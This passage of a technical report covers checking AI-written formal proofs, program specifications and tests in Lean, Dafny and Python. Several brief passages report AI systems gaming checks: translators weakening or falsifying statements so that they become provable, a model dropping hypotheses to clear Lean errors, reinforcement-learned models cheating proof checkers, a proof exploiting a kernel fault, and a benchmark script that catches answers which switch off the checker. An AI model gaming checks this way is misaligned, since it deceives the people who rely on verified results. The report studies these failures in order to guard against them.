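The last line means that the set `s` contains a point `x` where `f` is at least as large as at every other point `y` of `s`. The formal statement is false because the empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, yet it contains no point `x`. The statement still looks right, and Lean accepts it as well formed. The theorem needs one more hypothesis, `(hne : s.Nonempty)`, which authors often leave unstated because they aren't thinking of the empty set.

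With a sound kernel, nobody can prove the faulty version. A system that also tries to disprove statements, as AlphaProof does, would disprove it easily, and Lean would then certify a disproof of something called `extreme_value`. Assuming the statement as an axiom would be worse. It implies that the empty set has a member, which is a contradiction, so any proof that depends on it would establish nothing.

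*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is harder to spot. A textbook states that if a nonempty set *G* of real *n*-by-*n* matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The proof on paper takes one line. For any *A* in *G*, its inverse is also in *G*, and so is their product, which is the identity. An AI system translated the hypotheses into Lean almost word for word.

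However, some matrices, called singular, have no inverse. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets the inverse of a singular matrix to the zero matrix. Let *G* be the set {0}, which contains only the zero matrix. The product of 0 with itself is 0, and by Mathlib's convention the inverse of 0 is also 0, so *G* meets every hypothesis but does not contain the identity matrix. The textbook leaves unstated the assumption that the matrices in *G* are invertible, but the Lean version needs it as an explicit hypothesis. Two language-model judges gave this translation 10 and 6 out of 10, and three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

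Both mistakes make the statement false, so a prover's failure would at least be a warning, but there is no such warning when a mistake makes a statement easier to prove. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took a correct step of reasoning that began with 3^*x* = 5 and ended with the number 45. They changed 45 to 51, which made the step wrong, and gave the altered step to Kimina, a model trained for translation into Lean. Kimina made *x* a natural number, although it had used a real number for the correct version. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an assumption that can never hold, so the wrong step became a provable theorem. People can also do this on purpose. Rute mentions proofs that look convincing only because contradictory assumptions appear a few lines above the theorem.

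### How often translations miss the meaning

Zhang and colleagues measured the problem on 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks. Their main system, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, could get a draft from a specialised model, search Mathlib and the web, and read Lean's error messages. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well formed) and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10.

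Of the agent's 227 translations, 198 compiled and 131 passed both judges. Three human reviewers, who did not see the judges' grades, examined all 67 that compiled but failed, and by majority found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. An expert also read 70 of the accepted translations and agreed that 67 were faithful. Extrapolating from these reviews, about 138 translations were faithful, so roughly three in ten of those that compiled were not.

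Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 produce more correct translations, but also more that compiled and were wrong. Without tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. An error message shows that a statement is malformed, and the model can clear it by dropping an awkward hypothesis instead of expressing it correctly. In runs with error messages, the judges accepted 83% of translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements take longer, which explains some of the drop, but answers that need many tries still deserve more suspicion.

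Newer models do much better. The specialised model in the last row of this table comes from a different benchmark with harder material.

| Translator | Source of the statements | Compiled | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | Four university textbooks | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | Same | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | Same | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | Same | 96% | 83% |
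| ReForm 8B, a small specialised model | Graduate textbooks | 19% | 10% |

*Percentages are of all statements. GPT-5.2 alone judged GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a smaller model judged ReForm 8B.*

The last row comes from *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. *MathAtlas* tested specialised or open models, all much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and ReForm did best on theorem statements. Advanced mathematics is hard to translate because its terms depend on long chains of earlier definitions. The median item in the collection has a chain of 17. If Mathlib lacks one of these definitions, the translator has to write it, and a mistake there changes the meaning of every statement that uses it. On about 700 items with the longest chains, the best model got 2.6% right.

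Cornish and colleagues measured how often translators turn a false claim into a true one. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions, had a language model alter each one to make it false, and let a prover try to prove or refute the translations. All four specialised translators frequently turned false steps into true statements. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, did this most often, probably because its training rewarded statements that turn out to be provable. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less often. These changes are harmless if the goal is to collect theorems, but they can hide the errors when someone uses Lean to check a model's reasoning.

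### How reliable the judges are

All but the last of these measurements require a judgment about whether a translation is faithful, which Lean cannot make because one of the two versions being compared is in ordinary language. Human experts come closest to a standard, but they disagree. When three reviewers marked translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, any two of them agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. Majorities can also be wrong. A check in Lean showed errors in at least three translations that the human majority had accepted in Zhang's study.

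Expert-curated benchmarks also contain errors. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ProofNet, a well-known collection of formal statements. The source textbook says early on that its theorems cover both real and complex numbers. The formal version covered only complex numbers, and other experts noticed the omission only later.

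Language models can usually judge whether a translation is faithful, but they often fail to identify everything wrong with it. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 460 pairs of statements, each with the source passages needed to judge it. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were 93% accurate, with equal weight on faithful and unfaithful pairs. But it found every defect in only 34% of the defective translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more, so someone who fixes only what it reports will often leave a defect behind. When the researchers withheld the source passages, some pairs no longer had a definite answer. Astra flagged only 28% of these cases and picked one reading in the rest without noting the ambiguity.

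A judge also becomes less useful as translators improve. By the reasoning behind the acceptance formula, the share of a judge's rejections that are real errors is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) / ( (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + *pb* )

where *p* is now the share of compiling translations that are faithful. Suppose the judge errs 10% of the time in both directions. If 70% of the translations are faithful, 79% of its rejections are real errors. If 99% are faithful, only 8% are. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that had compiled, and a closer review by two newer models, with access to Lean, found real errors in only 4. GPT-5.2 had given essentially identical translations a 10 in one case and a 2 in another. The 83% in the table is therefore probably too low for both models, although nobody has checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

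Lean can help check whether a formal translation is faithful by comparing it with a trusted one. If Lean can prove each statement from the other, the two are equivalent, so the new translation is also faithful. Failure to find such proofs is little evidence that they differ. Zhang's team tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations, and Lean proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 unresolved.

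Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use Lean without a trusted translation. A language model reads the original theorem and proposes probes, which are simpler claims that should or should not follow from it. The method then tries to derive each probe from the formal statement in Lean. For the faulty extreme value theorem, a good probe would be "the empty set has a member", which follows from the formal statement but not from the original theorem. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs with known alterations, the method caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. A language-model judge caught 63.3% of the altered statements. The method's weak point is that a model also has to translate the probes into Lean, and those translations can be wrong too.

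### What experts read, and a bet on whether it is enough

The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* starts with mechanical questions, such as whether the code compiles and which axioms it uses, and ends with whether the work proves what its author claims. Comparator and a second kernel check nearly everything before that last question, so experts can spend their time on the statement and the definitions behind it.

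How long it takes to check that a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean depends on who wrote the definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis there was almost nothing to check, because the statement was already in Mathlib. When a proof brings its own definitions, reviewers have to trace each one back to material they trust. They check how it behaves in extreme cases, such as the empty set, zero or a singular matrix, and ask for proofs of familiar facts that a correct definition should satisfy. Some specialists now want the community to be as suspicious of every new definition as it is of new axioms.

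In September 2026 two specialists bet $256, for charity, on whether someone will publish a flawed AI-written Lean proof of a significant result within a year that still passes Comparator. The flaw must take at least 48 hours to find while two or more experienced Lean programmers are examining the proof. Either a fault in Lean or a subtly wrong statement would count.

The specialist who expects this has a background in security and formal verification, and argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on proof checkers and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Experience in security also suggests that some faults will be where nobody thought to look.

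The other specialist, who writes metaprograms for the Mathlib project, also expects more kernel faults and more cheating, but thinks experts will catch them in time. Any proof that exploits the kernel has to pass through Comparator's export as plain data, which experts can examine in many ways. The Collatz proof fails a very simple test, because the front end rejects its strange definition when someone writes it back out as ordinary Lean code. Code that tampers with Lean also needs unusual commands, which a text search can find. The report of the kernel fault came three days after the Collatz disproof was published, but people who read the proof could recognize the cheating.

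These arguments are persuasive for faults in Lean. They are much weaker for a wrong theorem statement, because a search would find nothing malformed in it, and the second specialist admits having thought less about that possibility. The three reviewers of the matrix theorem had only a few lines to read, and one still gave it full marks.

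## Proving that a program meets its specification

To prove a program correct, someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it. A wrong specification does as much damage as a wrong formal statement in mathematics. Most specifications have a precondition, which describes the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output. Unlike a test suite, a proof covers every input that meets the precondition.

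### A specification for sorting

Suppose a program has to sort a list of whole numbers from smallest to largest. The obvious postcondition is that no number in the output comes before a smaller one. A program that always returns an empty list meets this postcondition, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Lean would accept a valid proof that this useless program meets the postcondition.

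Other incomplete postconditions let other wrong programs through:

| Postcondition | Wrong program that meets it | Its output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Return an empty list | nothing |
| In order, and as long as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and using only its numbers | Repeat the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| A rearrangement of the input | Return the input unchanged | 3, 1, 2 |
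| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | None | – |

In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write wrong programs that exploit weak specifications, and all four in the table appear in their sorting example. A rearrangement contains each number exactly as often as the input does. Every list of whole numbers has exactly one rearrangement in order, so no wrong output can satisfy the last postcondition.

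*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines a specification as sound if only correct programs can meet it, and complete if every correct program can. For a sorting program, the specification "the output is in order" is complete but not sound. An unsound specification causes false acceptances and an incomplete one causes false rejections, even when the proof checker is flawless.

The full sorting specification still puts no limit on running time. A program could meet it by trying every rearrangement until one is in order, which could take 2.4 × 10^18 tries for 20 numbers. *P³* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes meet a specification with a program whose running time grows exponentially.

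### How a tool proves a loop correct

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program sorts a list of numbers. It leaves out the body of `Insert`, which puts one number into its place in a sorted list.

```dafny
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Insert(x: int, ys: seq<int>) returns (zs: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(ys)
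  ensures Sorted(zs)
  ensures multiset(zs) == multiset(ys) + multiset{x}

method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(ys)
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
{
  ys := [];
  var n := 0;
  while n < |xs|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |xs|
    invariant Sorted(ys)
    invariant multiset(ys) == multiset(xs[..n])
  {
    ys := Insert(xs[n], ys);
    assert xs[..n+1] == xs[..n] + [xs[n]];
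    n := n + 1;
  }
  assert xs[..n] == xs;
}
```

`requires` marks a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. A multiset records how often each number occurs but not their order, so two lists with equal multisets are rearrangements of each other. `|xs|` is the length of the input and `xs[..n]` is its first `n` numbers. For the input `[3, 1, 2]`, the list `ys` starts empty and becomes `[3]`, then `[1, 3]`, then `[1, 2, 3]`.

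The verifier doesn't know how long the input will be, so it can't follow the loop pass by pass. The programmer therefore supplies loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. In this program they mean that `ys` is always in order and always a rearrangement of the numbers processed so far. Dafny turns them into conditions to prove:

1. The invariants hold at the start. `ys` is empty and `n` is 0, so `ys` is in order and contains the first zero numbers of the input.
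2. Each pass preserves them. If `ys` is in order, it meets the precondition of `Insert`, whose postconditions then guarantee that the new list is in order and has exactly one more number, `xs[n]`.
3. They give the postcondition at the end. The loop stops when `n` equals the length of the input, so `ys` is in order and contains all the input's numbers.

Dafny must also prove that the loop ends. The loop ends because the count of remaining numbers drops by one on every pass and can't go below zero.

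An automatic solver then looks for values that would make one of these conditions false. If it proves that there are none, the condition holds. If it stops without an answer, the programmer adds hints. The two `assert` lines are hints that state facts about lists that the solver may not derive on its own. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a widely used language.

With Lean and Rocq, the author writes out the proof instead. A sorting function in Lean usually calls itself, and a proof by induction on the length of the list replaces the loop invariant. This takes more effort than using a solver, but Ye and colleagues point out that solvers handle only some kinds of reasoning and give little information about why they failed. Lean shows which goals are still open, so a model can learn more from a failed attempt. *WybeCoder* (2026) combined solvers with Lean proofs for programs with loops,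 which raised its success rate on one benchmark from 15% to 55% with a small budget.

### Models that write the program, the specification and the proof

Proving software correct by hand is so slow that few projects attempt it. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took more than 20 person-years. An AI agent can now write a specification, a program and a proof from an English description, and revise them until the checker accepts the proof. It can also change the program to make the proof easier. But if the same model writes all three, it may write too weak a specification, such as one requiring only that a sorting program's output be in order, and the checker will still accept the proof.

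*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write a program and prove that it meets a given specification. It contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In one task, the program must add two binary numbers. The precondition is that every input digit is 0 or 1. The postcondition is that every output digit is also 0 or 1 and that the output equals the sum of the inputs. A script rejects answers that switch off the checker or weaken the specification.

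VERINA has 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores the program, the specification and the proof separately. CLEVER has 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval and is stricter. The model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a human, and then prove that its program meets the hidden specification.

In the tests by Bursuc and colleagues, nine models together solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. The researchers suspect that the models did worst in Lean because they had learned it mainly from mathematics.

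Scores then rose quickly. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested newer models on 423 of the Lean vericoding tasks. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports how the company's prover performed on VERINA. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agents on CLEVER.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Early result | Later result |
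|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, 423 Lean tasks | Program and proof | 22.5% (GPT-5) | 95.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| VERINA | Proof only | 4.9% (o3, one attempt) | 84.7% proved, 12.2% shown to be false (Aristotle) |
| CLEVER | Specification, program and proofs | 0.6% | 36.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Much of the gain came from letting models work with the checker for longer. In Yao's tests, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks when it had five attempts, no separate reasoning and access to only its last failed version. With reasoning, a search tool for Mathlib and a continuous record of Lean's errors, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty.

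By late 2026, small tasks no longer separated the best systems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports 100% on VERINA. In October, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a subset of VeriSoftBench, another Lean benchmark. A stricter rule about axioms reduced that to 89, and the test left out the other 400 tasks in the full benchmark. Scores are lower when the model has to write the program as well as the proof. In August, Gemini 3 Pro did both on 72% of VERINA's tasks, using the planning method from *P³*.

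### Faults in the specifications

The same tests exposed many wrong specifications. At least two people had reviewed every VERINA task, yet Aristotle showed that in 23 of them the reference program did not meet the reference specification. One of these programs picks the most frequent numbers in a list. In the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, the numbers 1 and 4 are tied, and the program did not put them in the order the postcondition required.

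Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 hidden specifications in CLEVER faulty, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Of these, 15 used "and" where the meaning required "if ... then". For example, no program can meet the specification "the list is not empty, and the output is its largest number" when the list is empty. Another task needs a program that follows the Collatz sequence until it reaches 1, and a proof that this program always stops would settle the Collatz conjecture.

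These faults make the 36.6% in the table too low as a measure of ability. In 151 of the 157 possible tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a specification that it judged to be a valid reading of the English and proved a program correct against it. This figure depends partly on the model's own judgment, although the researchers inspected its work. The faults also led to false acceptances, since Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. A successful proof did not reveal that the specification was wrong. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed far more of the faults.

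Bai and colleagues used tests instead of the model's judgment and got a much less favourable result. They expanded VERINA's tests to include more than 1,100 wrong outputs per task, on average, that a good specification should reject. On the expanded tests, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 86% of the tasks, but its specifications were correct for only 44%, down from 69% under the original tests. It had one attempt and no chance to revise, so today's agents would probably do better.

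Specifications that come from somewhere else can still be flawed. Bursuc and colleagues examined a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated from a different language.

### What lean-zip's proof left out

The best-known test of verified AI code on real software is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved in Lean that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original data. The size limit came from how Claude built the proof, and by June the Lean developers were presenting a version that lets the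 user choose the limit.

As with sorting, the theorem by itself allows useless programs. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The zlib tests and the other proofs are needed to show that lean-zip uses the right format. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send any file.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested lean-zip against such files. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't assume there was nothing to find. It ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically altered files over about 19 hours and found two faults.

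One bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes crashed the program. Nobody had written a specification for this part of lean-zip or proved anything about it.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. Arithmetic on a 64-bit machine starts again from zero at 2^64, so when *n* is 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It may then write far more than that, overwriting other data in memory. Attackers often exploit such faults. This one affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and kirancodes reported that a fix was waiting for approval. Lean's kernel had worked correctly,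 because a proof about a program's logic assumes that the runtime carries out that logic correctly.

The search found no memory faults in the verified code, partly because Lean's type system prevents many such faults even in unverified programs. The search looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so it provides weaker evidence that the output was always correct.

kirancodes compares the result with a study from 2011. Yang and colleagues had built Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it to look for faults in compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. One of them was CompCert, whose developers had used Rocq to prove that its output behaves as the source code requires. Csmith found no faults in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but did find some in the front end, which had no proof.

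It can also be hard for customers to tell which parts of a product a proof covers. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a company known for verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes CE Labs' reply that nobody had found a bug in the verified parts. The report and the reply can both be right, but anyone who installs the libraries also runs the unverified parts.

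### How much can anyone specify?

De Moura argues that cost has always been the obstacle to verified software and that AI is removing it. He proposes starting with components that other software depends on, such as cryptography, databases and compilers. Specifications needn't be difficult to write, because a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. For example, a program that sorts a list by trying every rearrangement is too slow for long lists, but it would make a good specification for a faster sorting program.

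The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024, set out to extend this approach to AI systems that act in the world. Under the plan, experts would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes. An AI system could then act only if there was a proof that, according to the model, the outcome would be acceptable.

The evidence on cost supports de Moura. At list prices, Yao's ten-call run with GPT-5.4 cost about $65 for all 423 tasks. Formal proofs in mathematics also take less work than they used to. De Moura reports that one mathematician and an AI agent formalised the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers grow, in three weeks and 25,000 lines of Lean. An earlier formalisation had needed dozens of people and more than a year. There is less evidence on large systems. Most benchmark tasks need fewer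 than 100 lines of code, and zlib follows a clear published standard. De Moura acknowledges that databases and distributed systems are harder, and that a 100,000-line compiler written by Anthropic's agents had no proof.

Sceptics object that most harmful behaviour has no formal definition. Whether a message is deceptive depends on what the reader already believes, and whether chemistry advice is dangerous depends on who uses it. A model of the world doesn't remove this difficulty, because a proof that relies on an inaccurate model may not hold in practice.

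The errors in CLEVER partly support the sceptics. Its tasks were short and had written descriptions, yet half the specifications were faulty and another 13 tasks could reasonably be read in more than one way. But 48 of the 80 faults were mistakes in writing Lean, which better tools could catch, and only 21 came from misreading the description. The errors are therefore a reason to check specifications carefully, but weaker evidence that some things are impossible to specify. De Moura accepts that a specification for a medical device or a voting system contains value judgments, but argues that writing them down formally at least lets the public examine them.

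A proof can also rule out one route to harm without defining harm. De Moura's example is encryption software whose running time must not depend on the secret key, since an attacker could otherwise work out the key by timing the program. Ordinary tests can easily miss such a leak, but a proof can rule it out. A similar proof could show that a program never opens a network connection. That wouldn't help with an AI agent whose job is to send email, because the agent needs a connection, and a rule about connections can't be used to separate helpful messages from fraudulent ones.

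## Writing tests automatically and measuring how good they are

Few programs have a formal specification, so programmers mostly rely on tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected result. A computer can easily generate millions of inputs and run the program on them, but something still has to supply the right output for each one. Software engineers call the source of the expected result the test oracle, and they call the difficulty of supplying it the oracle problem.

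### Where expected results come from

The simplest oracle is a person who works out the right output for a few inputs by hand, for example that sorting 1, 3, 2 should give 1, 2, 3. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who didn't think of an unusual input when writing these tests probably didn't think of it when writing the program either.

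Differential testing compares a program's results with those of a reference program that does the same job. The reference program can supply expected results for any number of inputs, but the method depends on it being right. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets.

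A property is a statement that should hold for every input, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any particular input. For example, decoding an encoded text should return the original, and the sine of π − *x* should equal the sine of *x*. In property-based testing, a tool generates inputs and looks for one that violates the property. Most properties, like the weak specifications for sorting, describe only part of what a program should do, so a wrong program can still pass.

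Several programs written separately for the same task can also check one another. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, describes TrickCatcher, a tool that runs the same inputs through a program and model-written variants of it. Agreement between programs can also reveal that a test's expected result is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the checks of a new benchmark, 24 of which caused false rejections. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. They learned to suspect the expected result whenever separately generated programs agreed with each other but not with it. However, agreement is weaker evidence when similar models wrote all the programs, because similar models make overlapping mistakes.

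A crash can reveal a fault without an oracle, since a program shouldn't crash, whatever it is meant to compute. But a badly written test can also cause a crash by using the program in a way its documentation forbids. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system that recorded 1,098 crashes in 20 software libraries and narrowed them down to 128 suspected faults, of which 102 were genuine. An earlier tool reported 316 suspected faults, of which only one was genuine. Checking for crashes also misses faults that make a program give a wrong answer without crashing.

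### How much a run of passes proves

If a program fails on a share *f* of all inputs, *N* independent random inputs will all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. When *f* is 1%, 300 such tests all pass about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees 300 passes and no failures can be about 95% confident that *f* is below 1%. In general, *N* passes in a row give the same confidence that *f* is below roughly 3/*N*.

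| Share of inputs that fail | All of 100 tests pass | All of 300 pass | All of 10,000 pass | All of 3 million pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 0.005% | almost never |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99% | 5% |

Hypothesis, a popular property-based testing tool for Python, tries 100 inputs by default (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*). If the inputs are independent and random, passing all 100 rules out only failure rates above about 3%.

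The formula also holds only if the test inputs resemble those the program will receive in use. An attacker can pick the one input in a million that fails. The fault in Lean's runtime affected only the 24 largest of 2^64 possible sizes, so a tester who picked sizes at random would need nearly 10^18 tries on average to hit one.

Testers therefore favour unusual inputs. For each HumanEval task, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs, then made about 1,000 more through small changes, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. Such inputs can expose rare faults much sooner, but they aren't independent random samples, so testers can't use the formula to calculate how much confidence a run of passes justifies.

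### Coverage and mutation testing

Coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of the branches at each "if", that the tests execute. Low coverage is a warning because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs, but high coverage is less informative. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 or more, and its program checks whether `total >= 50`. Tests with orders of 20 and 80 execute every line and both branches, yet they would still pass if the programmer had written `total > 50` by mistake. Only a test with an order of exactly 50 would reveal the error.

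Mutation testing measures how well tests detect mistakes in a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, such as `>` in place of `>=`. It then runs the tests on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them, and the best possible score may be below 100%. No general method can identify all of these mutants.

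In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis planted faults in three large Python projects. The projects' own tests caught 59% of the faults in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and only 16% in pandas. The researchers had chosen code changes that the existing tests didn't fully cover, so the percentages for whole projects are probably higher. On small benchmark programs, *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that a model's tests caught about 89% of planted faults when the model received feedback on which ones it had missed.

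Liu and colleagues' 2023 work allows a direct comparison of coverage and mutation testing. The team expanded HumanEval's tests from fewer than 10 per task to 764, and the score of GPT-4, then the strongest model, fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. For example, the old tests had accepted a program that was supposed to return the items two lists share, in sorted order. The program sorted the items but then converted them to a type of collection that doesn't preserve order.

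The team then looked for much smaller sets of tests that would be almost as strict. It tried keeping just enough tests to preserve the full set's branch coverage, to catch the same mutants, or to catch the same wrong programs written by other models.

| Tests used | Average number per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Selected for coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
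| Selected for mutants caught | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Selected for wrong model-written programs caught | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full expanded set | 764 | 76.2% |

*A lower score means that the tests caught more wrong programs.*

Choosing tests that catch planted faults (mutants) exposed more than twice as many additional errors as choosing tests by coverage, with almost the same number of tests. Choosing tests that catch real mistakes by other models worked even better, so planted faults are only a rough substitute for real mistakes.

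### Meta's tests for planted faults

Mutants can also tell a model which tests to write. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that the company used in late 2024 to guard its apps against privacy faults. The open model Llama 3.1 wrote both the faults and the tests:

1. The model reads about an earlier privacy fault and writes a copy of a class, a self-contained unit of code, with a similar fault in it.
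2. The system runs the existing tests on the faulty copy. It keeps the copy only if they all pass, which means that they miss the fault.
3. It discards copies identical to the original, and the model looks for others that differ in their text but would behave the same.
4. The model writes a new test. The system keeps it only if it passes on the original class and fails on the faulty copy.
5. An engineer decides whether to add the test to the project.

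From 10,795 classes, the system produced 9,095 copies that passed the existing tests. After step 3, 4,660 copies remained, and these led to 571 new tests. Nearly half of the new tests executed no additional lines, so a tool that judged tests only by coverage would have discarded them.

In Step 3, added comments could mislead the model into treating unchanged code as faulty. Of 381 mutants that people examined, 93 differed from the original only by a comment, often a note that the code contained a bug. When the system removed the added comments and discarded exact copies before this step, the share of equivalent mutants it detected rose from 47% to 96%.

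Engineers on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, although they thought only 36% were relevant to privacy. They often accepted a test because it covered an awkward case or untested code. The Messenger team accepted 90% and the WhatsApp team 56%, which may reflect the teams' habits as much as the quality of the tests.

All these tests pass on the current code, so they can catch only future faults. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta system that looks for faults in new code before it goes live. The system infers what a code change is for and how it could go wrong, then searches for tests that pass before the change and fail after it. Such a failure may reveal a fault or a change in behavior that the engineer intended. After filtering the failures with rules and models, the researchers asked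 engineers about 41 of them. Eight came from real faults, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33 took the engineers a few minutes each.

### Anthropic's search for broken properties

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that infers properties from existing code and looks for inputs that violate them. They ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It found a fault in NumPy, a widely used numerical library.

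The agent reads a function's code, its documentation and the code that calls it, then proposes properties that these sources support. NumPy's `wald` function draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values, so the agent proposed that no draw should be negative. It wrote this property as a Hypothesis test, which failed when the distribution's mean was 100 million.

When a test fails, the agent checks whether it can reproduce the problem, whether real users might supply such an input, and whether the code is supposed to have the property being tested. If the test was at fault, the agent revises it. Otherwise it writes a bug report with a short program that demonstrates the bug. It also re-examines tests that pass. In one run, it noticed that its test contained error-handling code that hid any failure. Without that code, the test failed and revealed a bug.

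The agent proposed fixing `wald` by replacing negative draws with zero or redrawing them. This would have hidden the cause, a loss of precision in the calculation. Maaz and colleagues corrected the formula themselves.

The agent produced 984 bug reports for $5,474. The researchers reviewed 50 of the reports that Claude had ranked in the top 80%, and judged 56% to be real faults and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of real faults could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. Keeping only reports with a perfect score removed most of the false alarms. Of those 21 reports, 18 described real faults and 17 were worth reporting.

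The researchers sent five reports to maintainers, who merged three fixes. One was for `wald`, and another was for an Amazon library function that should have split a collection into chunks but returned the first chunk every time. A fourth fix was still awaiting a decision. The maintainers of a date library rejected the fifth report, about Easter dates that didn't fall on a Sunday. They explained that the function followed the Julian calendar as intended, so the property the agent had inferred was sensible but didn't apply.

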